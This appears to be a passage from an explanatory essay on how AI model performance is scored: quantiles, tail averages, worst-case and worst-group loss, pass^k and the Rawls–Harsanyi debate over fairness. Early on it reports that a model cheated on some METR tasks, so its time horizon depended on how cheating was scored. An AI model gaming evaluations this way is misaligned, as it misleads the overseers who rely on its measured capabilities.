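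Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the shape of the fitted curve. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it fell more steeply. The ratio between two task lengths also doesn't show how much harder the longer task is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

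Other decisions can change a model's measured time horizon more than the choice of success level does. METR could not settle on one for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon at 50% success was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The choice of tasks matters too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

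### Training for most cases instead of all

Some researchers have used quantiles in training. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can cause a model to mislabel it. Adversarial training protects against such changes by minimising the loss under the worst one within an allowed range, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) suggests tolerating failure on a small fraction ρ of random changes. For each image, the method finds the smallest level that the loss exceeds on no more than that fraction of changes, which is the 1 − ρ quantile. It then averages these levels over all images.

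Because quantiles are hard to minimise directly, Robey and colleagues train on the tail average over the worst fraction ρ of changes. This average is never lower than the quantile, so reducing it also limits the quantile. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their model labelled 88.55% of images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, compared with 82.90% for the best competing method. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 93.82%, compared with 94.38% for ordinary training and 84.83% for that competing method.

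The loss in accuracy is small because an image has thousands of pixel values, and a random change to all of them seldom points in a direction that would alter the label. For a simple classification problem with d dimensions, Robey and colleagues prove that tolerating any fixed positive fraction of failures leaves a gap from the best ordinary accuracy that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The gap does not vanish if the model must withstand every change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this case for the proposal.

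Robey and colleagues suggested applying the idea to data from new sources, and Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, did so later that year. They use the word "domain" for a source such as a hospital, or one of the automatic cameras that photograph wildlife. A developer has data from some cameras and wants a model that will work on others. *Quantile risk minimisation* finds the model with the lowest t for which

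P{average loss in a new domain ≤ t} ≥ q.

The q-quantile across domains is the worst domain at q = 100% and the median domain at q = 50%. Eastwood and colleagues average within each domain, here a camera, and take the quantile across cameras. Robey and colleagues had earlier taken a quantile within each image and averaged across images.

The quantile is useful here because a model with a good average may still fail at many cameras, and nobody can guarantee good results at every possible camera after seeing only some of them. To estimate it, Eastwood and colleagues smooth the training cameras' losses into a curve whose tail extends past the worst loss, which allows for worse cameras in future.

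Eastwood and colleagues trained models on photographs from 243 cameras and tested them on 48 others. Compared with ordinary training, training for the 90% quantile of the loss across cameras lowered that quantile from 2.73 to 1.81. It also lowered the mean loss from 1.31 to 0.98, even though ordinary training aims to minimize the mean. They suggest that the test cameras were too few or too difficult to be a fair sample. Training for the 25% quantile made that quantile worse, at 0.46 compared with 0.42 from ordinary training. On a dataset of molecules with more than 40,000 test domains, ordinary training did give the lowest mean. Training for the 99% quantile improved that quantile only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46, but reduced the loss in the worst domain from 16.04 to 7.16.

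The value of q is a literal probability only if there are many training domains and future domains come from the same mix. Several standard collections have only four or six domains. With so few, a higher q still makes training more cautious, but a q of 90% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the next hospital will get the stated result.

### What a quantile leaves out

Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was very reliable under random changes, but it labelled only 0.71% of images correctly when an attacker chose the change. An ordinarily trained model labelled 1.25% correctly, and the best adversarially trained model labelled 50.02% correctly. A quantile doesn't measure how bad the cases beyond it are, so a developer can improve it by accepting worse results on those cases. Lowering C's loss from 1 to 0.9 on 99 cases would improve its 95% quantile even if the last loss rose from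 40 to 4,000. The neglected cases may also belong to the same people every time, as when a speech recogniser fails every speaker of one dialect.

Defenders can reply that random changes are the right test for some uses. If the changes come from camera noise, nobody is searching for the one that defeats the model, so the 0.71% figure matters little. It matters more than the 88.55% figure when attackers are searching for that change. Part of this dispute is therefore a factual one about where a model will be used.

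They can also say that the size of an extreme loss is often a guess. If nobody knows whether C's bad case is a loss of 40 or 4,000, the mean depends mostly on that guess, while the 95% quantile does not depend on it. This is a good reply when the sizes are unknown or when everything past some point is equally bad, but a weak one when the sizes are known and someone has to bear the loss.

Quantiles can also understate risk when systems are combined. Suppose each of two independent faults has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise causes none. The 95% quantile of the loss from each fault is 0. But the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the 95% quantile of the total loss is 100. Two components can therefore each pass a test based on the 95% quantile while the system built from them fails it. The mean avoids this problem because expected losses always add up,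 in this case 4 + 4 = 8.

The problem grows with the number of parts. With 20 such faults, the chance that at least one occurs is about 56%, and even the median cost is 100. Metavert gives a similar calculation for agents: a chain of 20 steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only 36% of the time.

The natural defence is to apply the quantile to the whole system, since users experience the combined loss from all its parts. In the two-fault example this gives the correct answer of 100. But suppliers often have to certify parts before assembly, and a developer who can choose what counts as a separate system can split a failing product into two passing ones.

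Raising the level only partly solves the problem. At 97%, each of the two faults has a quantile of 100 and fails. But two independent faults with a probability of 2% each would still pass separately at that level and fail together, because the chance of at least one is 3.96%, more than the 3% allowed. Whatever level below 100% a regulator picks, some faults will be just rare enough to pass. In finance, where the quantile is called *value at risk*, Robey and colleagues note that practitioners often replace it with the tail average.

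## The case for averaging the worst outcomes

If the loss on Model C's one bad case rose from 40 to 4,000, its 95% quantile would not change, but the average of its worst 10% of cases would rise from 4.9 to 400.9. Like the mean, this tail average depends on how severe the bad cases are, but good results on the other cases cannot offset them.

Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, give reasons for averaging the worst outcomes: a medical system must avoid killing patients, and a bankrupt firm or a wrecked robot cannot keep operating. The long-run argument for the average assumes that whoever bears the losses will survive to benefit from better results later. That assumption fails where one disaster can end the process.

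If the worst fraction α of cases is not a whole number of cases, the average includes only part of one case. The worst 2.5% of Model C's hundred cases consists of one case with a loss of 40, one with a loss of 1, and half of another with a loss of 1. The total loss is 40 + 1 + 0.5 = 41.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives an average of 16.6.

Ties at the quantile need similar care. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* points out that the tail average is in general neither the mean of all losses at or above the quantile nor the mean of those strictly above it. Model C's 90% quantile is 1. All hundred of its losses are at least 1, so the first mean is 1.39. Only one loss is above 1, so the second mean is 40. The tail average is the mean of the worst ten losses, which is 4.9.

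Papers also label the measure differently. Soma and Yoshida label it by the share of cases they average, α, while others use the share they leave out, 1 − α. "CVaR at 0.05" in one paper can therefore be the same number as "CVaR at 0.95" in another. CVaR is also called *expected shortfall*, *average value-at-risk* and *superquantile*.

### A threshold that moves

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to compute the tail average without finding the quantile first. If L is the loss on a random case and E stands for the mean, then

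tail average = min over θ of θ + E[max(L − θ, 0)]/α.

Raising the threshold θ by a tiny amount d increases the first term by d and reduces the second by d/α times the share of cases whose loss exceeds θ. The sum therefore falls as long as more than a fraction α of cases lie above θ, and rises once fewer do, so it is lowest when θ is the 1 − α quantile. The second term is then the average amount by which losses in the worst fraction α of cases exceed θ, and adding θ gives the average loss of those cases.

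For Model C with α = 0.1, the best threshold is θ = 1. Only one case in a hundred exceeds it, by 39, so the mean excess is 0.39. Dividing by 0.1 gives 3.9, and adding θ gives 4.9. Other thresholds give higher totals, such as 13.9 for θ = 0 and 5.8 for θ = 2. For Model A every θ from 0 to 10 gives the same total, 10, because exactly a tenth of its cases lie above any threshold in that range.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously. A follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers losses that take discrete values, as in the hundred cases.

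The formula also describes a firm that sets aside a reserve θ now and later pays 1/α times any loss beyond it. The tail average is the firm's total expected cost when it chooses the reserve that minimizes that cost. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* illustrates this with two future costs, where a negative cost is income. The first is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1, and the second anywhere between −8 and 2. The second has the lower mean, −3 against −0.25. Both have an expected excess over zero of 0.2, so a penalty on costs above zero does not distinguish them. But if the firm can choose its reserve and α is 0.2, the first is better, with a total expected cost of 0.75 against 1.

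No fixed per-case loss can reproduce the ranking of models by tail average. The formula can because its threshold, θ, depends on the model's whole set of results. For any one value of θ, the expression is an ordinary mean of a modified loss, so developers can train for it with small random batches.

### What happens if bad cases become more common

A second method gives the same number. Each test case starts with a weight of 1/100. An opponent then changes the weights to make the average loss as high as possible, but they must still add up to 1, and none may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.1, no case may have a weight above 1/10. For Model C, the opponent puts 1/10 on the loss of 40 and spreads the other 9/10 over losses of 1. The weighted average is 4 + 0.9, or 4.9 again. In general, the opponent does best by giving the worst cases the maximum weight until the total reaches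 1, so the result is the average loss over the worst fraction α.

*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* describes two people who would therefore agree. Mr. Averse trusts the data but dislikes risk, so he uses the tail average. Ms. Ambiguous is indifferent to risk but distrusts the data, so she takes the highest mean over all the permitted weights. Even someone who cares only about the mean therefore has reason to use the tail average if bad cases may be up to 1/α times as common after release as in the test. Reweighting cannot protect against kinds of case that were missing from the test.

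By the same argument, if a group makes up at least a fraction α of the cases, its average loss cannot exceed the tail average, since singling it out multiplies its members' weights by no more than 1/α. With α = 0.2, the tail averages of A, B and C are 5, 2 and 2.95. These are the highest average losses that any 20 of the hundred people could have. The developer can calculate this limit without knowing who belongs to which group, which helps when the data leave out ethnicity or income. But the limit can be far above the groups' actual average losses, as it is when A's large losses are spread evenly over the groups.

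### Four axioms and the one that quantiles fail

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms that any sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy. Restated for losses, these axioms define what it means for a measure ρ to be *coherent*.

- **Monotonicity.** If one model's loss is never higher than another's on any case, its ρ is not higher either. Improving a model on some cases and harming it on none should never count against it.
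- **Translation.** Adding a fixed amount c to every loss adds c to ρ. This keeps ρ in the same units as the losses, so a bank can read it as the money it needs to hold.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number. Switching from pounds to pence should not change which option is better.
- **Subadditivity.** The ρ of two losses added together is no more than the sum of their separate ρs. If each part of a system stays within its own limit, the whole stays within the sum of the limits.

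Quantiles satisfy the first three properties but not the fourth, so two components can each pass a test that their combination fails. The tail average satisfies all four, and the reweighting argument gives a short proof of the fourth. The combination's tail average is its average loss under the permitted weights that make that average highest. Under those weights, it equals the sum of the two components' average losses. Neither of these can exceed that component's own tail average, which is the highest average that any permitted weights can produce. For two independent faults, each with a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100, the average over the worst 5% is 80 for each fault and 103.2 for both together, less than the sum of 160.

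Subadditivity also affects which choices a measure favours. In an example from *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, an investor divides a million dollars between two independent bets. Each bet earns one dollar per dollar staked with a probability of 90% and loses two with a probability of 10%. The 90% quantile of the loss favours staking everything on one bet, where it is −1 million, a profit. Splitting the money equally cuts the chance of losing two million from 10% to 1%, but adds an 18% chance of losing half a million, which raises the quantile to 0.5 million. The tail average over the worst 10% favours the equal split, with a loss of 0.65 million against 2 million for a single bet.

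The axioms can be disputed. Homogeneity is doubtful for a large holding that its owner could sell in a crisis only by driving down the price, because doubling the holding may then more than double the risk. The axioms also do not single out the tail average, since the mean and the worst case are coherent too. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* reports a later theorem that only tail averages meet four conditions: the measure is monotonic, satisfies a technical condition on limits, depends only on the loss distribution, and gives no discount for combining losses that are at their worst in the same event. The theorem does not specify α.

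### Measures with a dial

A tail average over the worst 10% of cases ignores the other 90%. Suppose Model G has a loss of 0 on 90 cases and 2.1 on the remaining 10, while Model B has a loss of 2 on all 100. The tail average is 2.1 for G and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. Few people would choose B, though, because G is much better on 90 cases and only slightly worse on 10.

Other measures count every case but give more weight to the bad ones. Holland and Tanabe describe three families of these measures, each with a setting that controls how much extra weight the bad cases get.

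| Measure | Formula | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral measure | ∫ w(u) Q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1 | the weights w |
| Exponentially tilted loss | (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)] | the number γ |
| Optimised certainty equivalent | min over θ of θ + E[φ(L − θ)] | the penalty function φ |

A *spectral measure* is a weighted average of the losses, sorted from smallest to largest, where w(u) is the weight on Q(u), the quantile at level u. The weights average 1 and never fall as the losses get worse. Equal weights give the mean, while the tail average has weights of 0 up to 1 − α and 1/α beyond it. A mixture of the two is also a spectral measure, and the tail average's share of it can be adjusted. If the tail is the worst 10%, A ranks first among the original three models when that share is below about 7%, C ranks first between 7% and 17%, and B ranks first above that. Even with a share of 90%, G beats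 B, at 1.91 against 2.

The *exponentially tilted loss* passes each loss through an exponential, takes the mean, and converts the result back with a logarithm. It approaches the mean as its parameter γ approaches 0, and the worst case as γ grows. A is best for γ up to about 0.15 and B beyond that. C is never best, because the exponential gives so much weight to its single loss of 40. The tilted loss is not coherent. Its ranking can change when the losses are converted to other units, unless γ is converted too, so a value such as γ = 0.1 is meaningful only if the units are stated.

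The *optimised certainty equivalent* generalises Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Its penalty φ(x) is convex and never decreasing, equals 0 at x = 0, and in the smooth case has a slope of 1 there. Setting φ(x) to max(x, 0)/α gives the tail average, and setting it to (exp(γx) − 1)/γ gives the tilted loss. Adding 1.9 for each unit of loss above θ and subtracting 0.9 for each unit below gives a mixture of 90% mean and 10% tail average over the worst tenth. For Model C the best threshold is again 1, and the result is 1 + 1.9 × 0.39 = 1.741. This family may be easiest to explain to someone who thinks in terms of budgets, because φ is the penalty for going over.

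### A philosophical defence

The reasons so far for weighting bad outcomes more heavily have been practical. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the practice as rational in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Buchak adds a third element to the utilities and probabilities of expected utility theory, the weight a person gives to doing badly compared with doing well. Two people can agree on the utilities and probabilities and still reasonably differ on this weight.

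In Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, the possible utilities are sorted from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Let pᵢ be the probability of getting uᵢ or better. The value of the gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The person is sure of at least u₁, and each possible improvement is weighted by r(p), where p is its probability. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with probability 1/2 counts for a quarter of its size. If we treat losses as negative utilities, r(p) = p² gives A a value of −1.9, B −2 and C −1.78, so C is best. The tail average fits the same formula, where r is 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1.

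Buchak's theory permits a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of the same people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because the second pair of options only adds an 89% chance of $1 million to each option in the first. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the options in the first pair have values of 0.020 and 0.012, and those in the second have values of 1 and 0.990, which matches these preferences.

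Expected utility theorists object chiefly that such a person cannot carry out a plan consistently. Take the thousand cases made by adding 900 easy ones to the original hundred, and suppose a developer must choose a model for one of them, drawn at random. The developer judges by the average of the worst 10%, which is 1.0 for model A and 2.0 for model B, and so prefers A. Someone then offers a free test that will reveal whether the case is easy. If it is, the models do equally well. If it is one of the original hundred, the tail average becomes 10 for A and 2 for B, and the developer switches to B. A developer who takes the test therefore ends up with B's results whenever the choice matters, despite having rated B worse at the start. By the developer's own standard, it would have been better to refuse the test. Someone who judges by the mean prefers A at the start and has no reason to switch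 after the test.

Buchak accepts that risk-averse people may sometimes turn down free evidence and argues that this can be rational. Such people can also foresee that they will want to switch plans, or commit to the original one. The objection is serious for a developer who can test each case and change models midway. It is weaker when someone evaluates a finished model once, on a fixed set of cases, because they learn nothing new between judging the model and making the decision.

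Buchak later applied the theory to groups of people in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, picks the model with the lowest average loss only because Harsanyi assumed that the chooser maximizes expected utility. A chooser who gives extra weight to doing badly gives extra weight to the people who are worst off relative to others. This amounts to a spectral measure across people, so the starting point Harsanyi used to defend the mean also yields a moral case for something like the tail average.

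### Who uses it

In 1999 Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote that the tail average was not yet a standard in finance, although it was becoming more common in insurance. The financial crisis of 2007–09 changed that. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, had used the 99% quantile to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. In 2012 it proposed moving to a tail average, because a quantile does not reflect the size of the losses beyond it. Its January 2016 standard uses the average of the worst 2.5%.

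The change makes little difference to a bank whose losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, because the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the average of the worst 2.5% is 2.34. The two measures differ more when rare losses are large. If a position has a 0.9% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, its 99% quantile is 0, but the average of its worst 2.5% is $360. Under the old rule, a trader could collect fees for taking on such positions without adding to the required capital. Under the Committee's new rule, banks still test their risk models by counting the days on which losses exceed a quantile.

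SHARP, by Abhishek and colleagues, compares social harm from language models. Its main measure is the average over the worst 5% of prompts, because the researchers were concerned with rare, severe failures. Their results give less reason to prefer this measure over the mean than they claim. The two measures rank only one pair of models differently, and that pair's 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures. The researchers also present GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as an example where changing the measure reverses the decision, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both.

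The paper states that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In its table, however, any two models whose tail averages differ by a factor of two have means that differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The choice of judges had more effect than the choice of measure. Leaving out either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge reversed three pairs in the ranking by tail average.

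The tail was more useful for finding what goes wrong in the worst answers. SHARP scores four kinds of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Unreliable claims had the highest mean score for all 11 models. But over the worst 5% of prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, bias accounted for 44% of the total harm score and unreliable claims for 19%. A developer who looked only at the means might have wrongly started with unreliable claims.

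### Is α arbitrary?

SHARP averages the worst 5% of prompts, and the Basel standard averages the worst 2.5% of losses. Critics can fairly ask why the cutoff isn't 4% or 10%, especially since the choice can determine which model ranks first, as it does among A, B and C.

The mean and the worst case are also choices of α, at 1 and close to 0, but this reply does not settle much. Defenders of the mean can justify α = 1 with the independence axiom, and nobody has a comparable argument for 5%.

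The exact value of α often matters little. Someone comparing A, B and C does not need to choose between 1% and 30%, because B is best throughout that range. Small changes in α also have small effects on the tail average, while a quantile can change sharply between nearby levels. Model A's quantile jumps from 0 to 10 between the 90% and 91% levels, but its tail average falls only from 10 to 9.1 as α rises from 10% to 11%. Abhishek and colleagues recomputed their ranking with the worst 10% and the worst 2.5%. Judging by the rank correlations they report, each change reversed only one pair of models. The ranking was therefore very stable, although replacing the tail average with the mean also reversed only one pair.

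Facts about the application can narrow the choice of α further. If a developer wants to limit the average loss of every group that makes up at least 8% of users, α should be 0.08. If bad cases could be up to five times as common after release as in the test, α should be 0.2. If a firm pays 20 times as much to cover a loss in an emergency as it would have paid to prepare for it, α should be 0.05. Other people can check and dispute each of these numbers. The Basel Committee chose 2.5% for a more pragmatic reason. It wanted to capture about as much risk as the old 99% quantile while making the results more stable, so its choice relies on an earlier figure that was itself a convention.

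These replies are weaker when the purpose is vague. Designers of a general-use benchmark have no particular group, data shift or emergency cost in mind, and they usually borrow the 5% from finance or statistics. The charge of arbitrariness is then correct, and to avoid it they have to find out who will rely on the score and how much a bad case would harm them. Replacing the cut-off at α with the gradual weights of a spectral measure does not help, since the designers would then have to justify a whole curve instead of one number.

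## The case for the worst case

Judging models by their worst case removes the need to choose α, because only the largest loss counts. But someone still has to choose which possibilities to take the maximum over. These may be altered versions of an input, groups of people, repeated runs of a task, or populations the model may be used on after release.

| What varies | Measure |
|---|---|
| Inputs | average over cases x of [max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(h; x′)] |
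| Groups | max over groups g of L(h; g) |
| Runs | average over tasks of [max over attempts 1 to k of the loss] |
| Populations | max over populations P in S of L(h; P) |

Here N(x) is the set of allowed altered versions of the input x, such as all images whose pixels differ from those of x by at most a stated amount. L(h; g) and L(h; P) are the average losses of model h in group g and on population P, and S is the set of populations under consideration.

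All four worst-case measures still include an average. The measures for inputs and runs take the maximum within each case and then average over cases, which is appropriate when an attacker can pick a different change for every image. If a developer does not know which hospital's patients the model will serve, the measures for groups and populations fit better, because they average within each group or population and then take the maximum.

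The simplest reason to measure the worst case is that an attacker can look for it. A spammer can rewrite a message until the filter lets it through, even if the filter would catch most of the rewrites. Another reason is uncertainty about the mix of cases. Model D fails nobody in one group and 40% of another, while model F fails 30% of each. With groups of equal size, D fails fewer people overall. If the second group grows to more than 75% of users, D fails more people than F, whose failure rate is 30% whatever the mix. A limit on the worst-group loss also limits the average loss for every possible mix of the groups, provided that the losses within each group stay the same.

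### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability θ on each independent attempt. The chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k, is θ^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − θ)^k. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, pass^k is 1 minus the expected worst loss in k attempts, and pass@k is 1 minus the expected best loss.

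An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts, and a one in 100 million chance of failing all eight. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, it would need a success rate of about 98.7%.

A benchmark's average success rate does not determine either number, because it can mix tasks the system always completes with tasks it always fails, as METR's 50% horizon does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has only that 43% chance of completing a given task all eight times. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it completes 90% of the tasks all eight times. Its failures are also easier to plan around, because a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

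*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass^k as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, and interprets a low pass^k combined with a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. A high pass@k shows that the model can produce a solution, which may encourage a developer to train it to do so more often. But *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the model will perform after that training.

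*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports how many tasks an agent gets entirely right in at least one of three attempts and how many it gets entirely right in all three. On 48 tasks in the "go" tier, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right at least once on 26 tasks and all three times on 15. On the 18 tasks in another tier, it never got every decision right, so both measures were 0. A small gap between the measures can therefore mean consistent failure or consistent success.

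Evaluators can also estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs in two ways. Li and colleagues, who ran each office task 20 times, raise the observed success rate to the power k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* instead takes the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. For an agent with 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, the first method gives 43% and the second gives 35%. The second method is right on average over repeated evaluations. The first overstates reliability on average, because when the observed rate is raised to a high power, a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

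### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

Harsanyi's imaginary chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and so prefers the lowest average loss. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people who choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will hold or the probability of holding each one.

None of the parties in Rawls's original position can reasonably expect more than an equal share or rationally accept less, so they begin with equality. Rawls assumes that they do not envy one another, so they then allow inequalities that leave everyone better off than under an equal division. Those who gain least have a kind of veto, and anyone who gains more must be able to justify the arrangement to them. This leads to the *difference principle*, which requires that inequalities in income and wealth benefit the worst-off once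 equal liberties and fair opportunities are secure.

Model F is an equal division of this kind, with 30% failures in each group. Switching to D would help the first group but raise failures in the second to 40%, so the second group would veto it. Neither group would veto a switch to a model that failed on 5% of the first group and 25% of the second. Minimising the worst-group loss leads to the same choices.

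Rawls also compares his principles to the *maximin rule*, which ranks options by their worst outcomes and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. For losses, this means minimising the maximum. He writes that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty" and gives three conditions that make it plausible:

- The chooser has no probabilities, or has very good reason to distrust them.
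- The chooser cares little about doing better than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

A hospital group buying a diagnostic model may come close to meeting all three conditions. It may not know how patients at its next hospital will differ, it may be satisfied with a model that meets a set standard everywhere, and it would find a model that misses most cancers at a single site intolerable. A retailer choosing a sales forecaster usually meets none of them, because it has years of records, profits from every improvement, and can survive a bad week.

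In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things". A developer can therefore judge a model by its worst-off group while averaging over uncertain conditions such as the weather. A developer can also assume the worst about which inputs will arrive without taking any view about fairness.

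### Harsanyi's reply

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. His best-known example is a person in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid local job and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death, and under maximin the person should stay in New York however small the risk.

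Rawls's conditions exclude this case because travellers have good statistics on crashes and the person cares a great deal about the better job. The example is a strong argument against using maximin everywhere, which Rawls had already rejected.

The same problem arises between people, and the conditions help less there. Suppose one model gives each of a million users a loss of 2. Another gives 999,999 of them a loss of 0 and the last one a loss of 2.01. Someone who minimises the largest individual loss must choose the first model, so a tiny extra harm to one person outweighs a large benefit to everyone else. The extra 0.01 could even be the expected loss from a very small risk.

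Rawls himself discusses a version of this objection. He says it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He also compares an option that pays either 0 or n with one that pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always picks the second, since 1/n is more than 0, but Rawls grants that this is irrational when n is large enough. Part of his answer is that the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, where such choices don't arise. Equal opportunity and competition link people's prospects, so the better-off cannot gain a billion dollars while the worst-off lose a penny.

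This answer does not work well for learned models. A developer can often adjust a model in small steps, and nothing like a labour market ensures that a change that greatly helps most users will also help the rest. If the developer can make the model much better for one group by making it very slightly worse for another, the objection applies in full.

Measuring the worst group's average loss instead of the worst individual's weakens Harsanyi's objection. If the million users fall into groups of 1,000, the second model's worst-group loss is 2.01/1,000, or about 0.002, far below the first model's 2. One person's small extra harm no longer decides which model scores better. The objection is strongest when groups are very small, but averaging over large groups can hide serious harm to a few members.

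Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls withheld probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent an ideal of impersonality. On this reading, their disagreement was not mainly a technical one about decision theory.

### Helping the worst-off or closing the gap

The difference principle does not require equality. Suppose model J fails 10% of one group and 20% of another, while model K fails 25% of each. J treats both groups better, so it also has the lower worst-group loss. But a developer who minimises the gap between the groups will choose K, because its gap is zero and J's is ten percentage points. This illustrates what philosophers call the *levelling-down objection* to equality, which is that a change can make things more equal by harming some people and helping nobody.

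In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many common fairness methods level down. Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. Its *recall*, the share of future cancer patients whom it flags as high risk, is lower for Black patients than for white patients. The developer can change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The change is usually worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

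Eventually, further changes would cause too many false alarms, and a gap in recall may remain. The developer can still close the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk", but then more white patients go without follow-up care and no Black patient benefits.

Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients will develop cancer, and the system flags 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Flagging 70 of the Black patients instead would find ten more cancers. Also reducing the number of white patients flagged to 70 would equalise recall but miss ten more cancers, returning the total found to 140.

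Developers seldom set out to lower the better-off group's recall. But a requirement of equal recall can be met at different levels of recall, so they typically pick the most accurate model that meets it. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have uncertain predictions, so the way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is to raise one group's recall and lower the other's. Raising the worse-off group's recall all the way to the better-off group's level would mean overturning predictions that are more likely to be right.

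Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with two widely used toolkits. In Fairlearn, they ran the standard introductory example on census data three times, each time requiring a different rate to be equal for men and women. They also allowed more complex decision trees, so that the model could treat the groups differently. Each time, the toolkit improved the chosen rate for the disadvantaged group and worsened it for the advantaged one. Men were the advantaged group on two of the rates and women on the third. In an example on German credit data, IBM's AI Fairness 360 also raised the rate for women and lowered it for men.

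These tests show that the better-off group lost, but not how much of that loss was avoidable. The worse-off group gained in each test, so the tests are less extreme than the choice of K over J. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced average recall for every group. A developer who reports only the gap will not notice such losses, because the gap does not show whether either group's rate rose or fell.

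Worst-group loss rules out K, but it does not fully prevent levelling down. If J's failure rate in the first group rose from 10% to 20%, its worst-group loss would still be 20%. A developer can fix this by breaking ties on the next-worst group, a rule called *leximin*. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rates, such as a recall of at least 75% in every group. They call this "levelling up", because no group has to do worse once every group meets the minimum. Meeting the minimum still reduces accuracy, and someone has to decide where to set it.

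Equality measures have better uses than choosing a model. Mittelstadt and colleagues, for example, accept them as a warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways. The objection to equality measures is also weaker when a model distributes a fixed number of places. If an employer has 50 jobs, selecting fewer applicants from one group leaves places for another. But withholding a cancer diagnosis from a white patient does not give it to anyone else.

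### Regret instead of loss

The population with the largest losses may be one where every model does badly. Suppose two models may meet either of two populations.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of model X | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Loss of model Y | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Regret of model X | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Regret of model Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |

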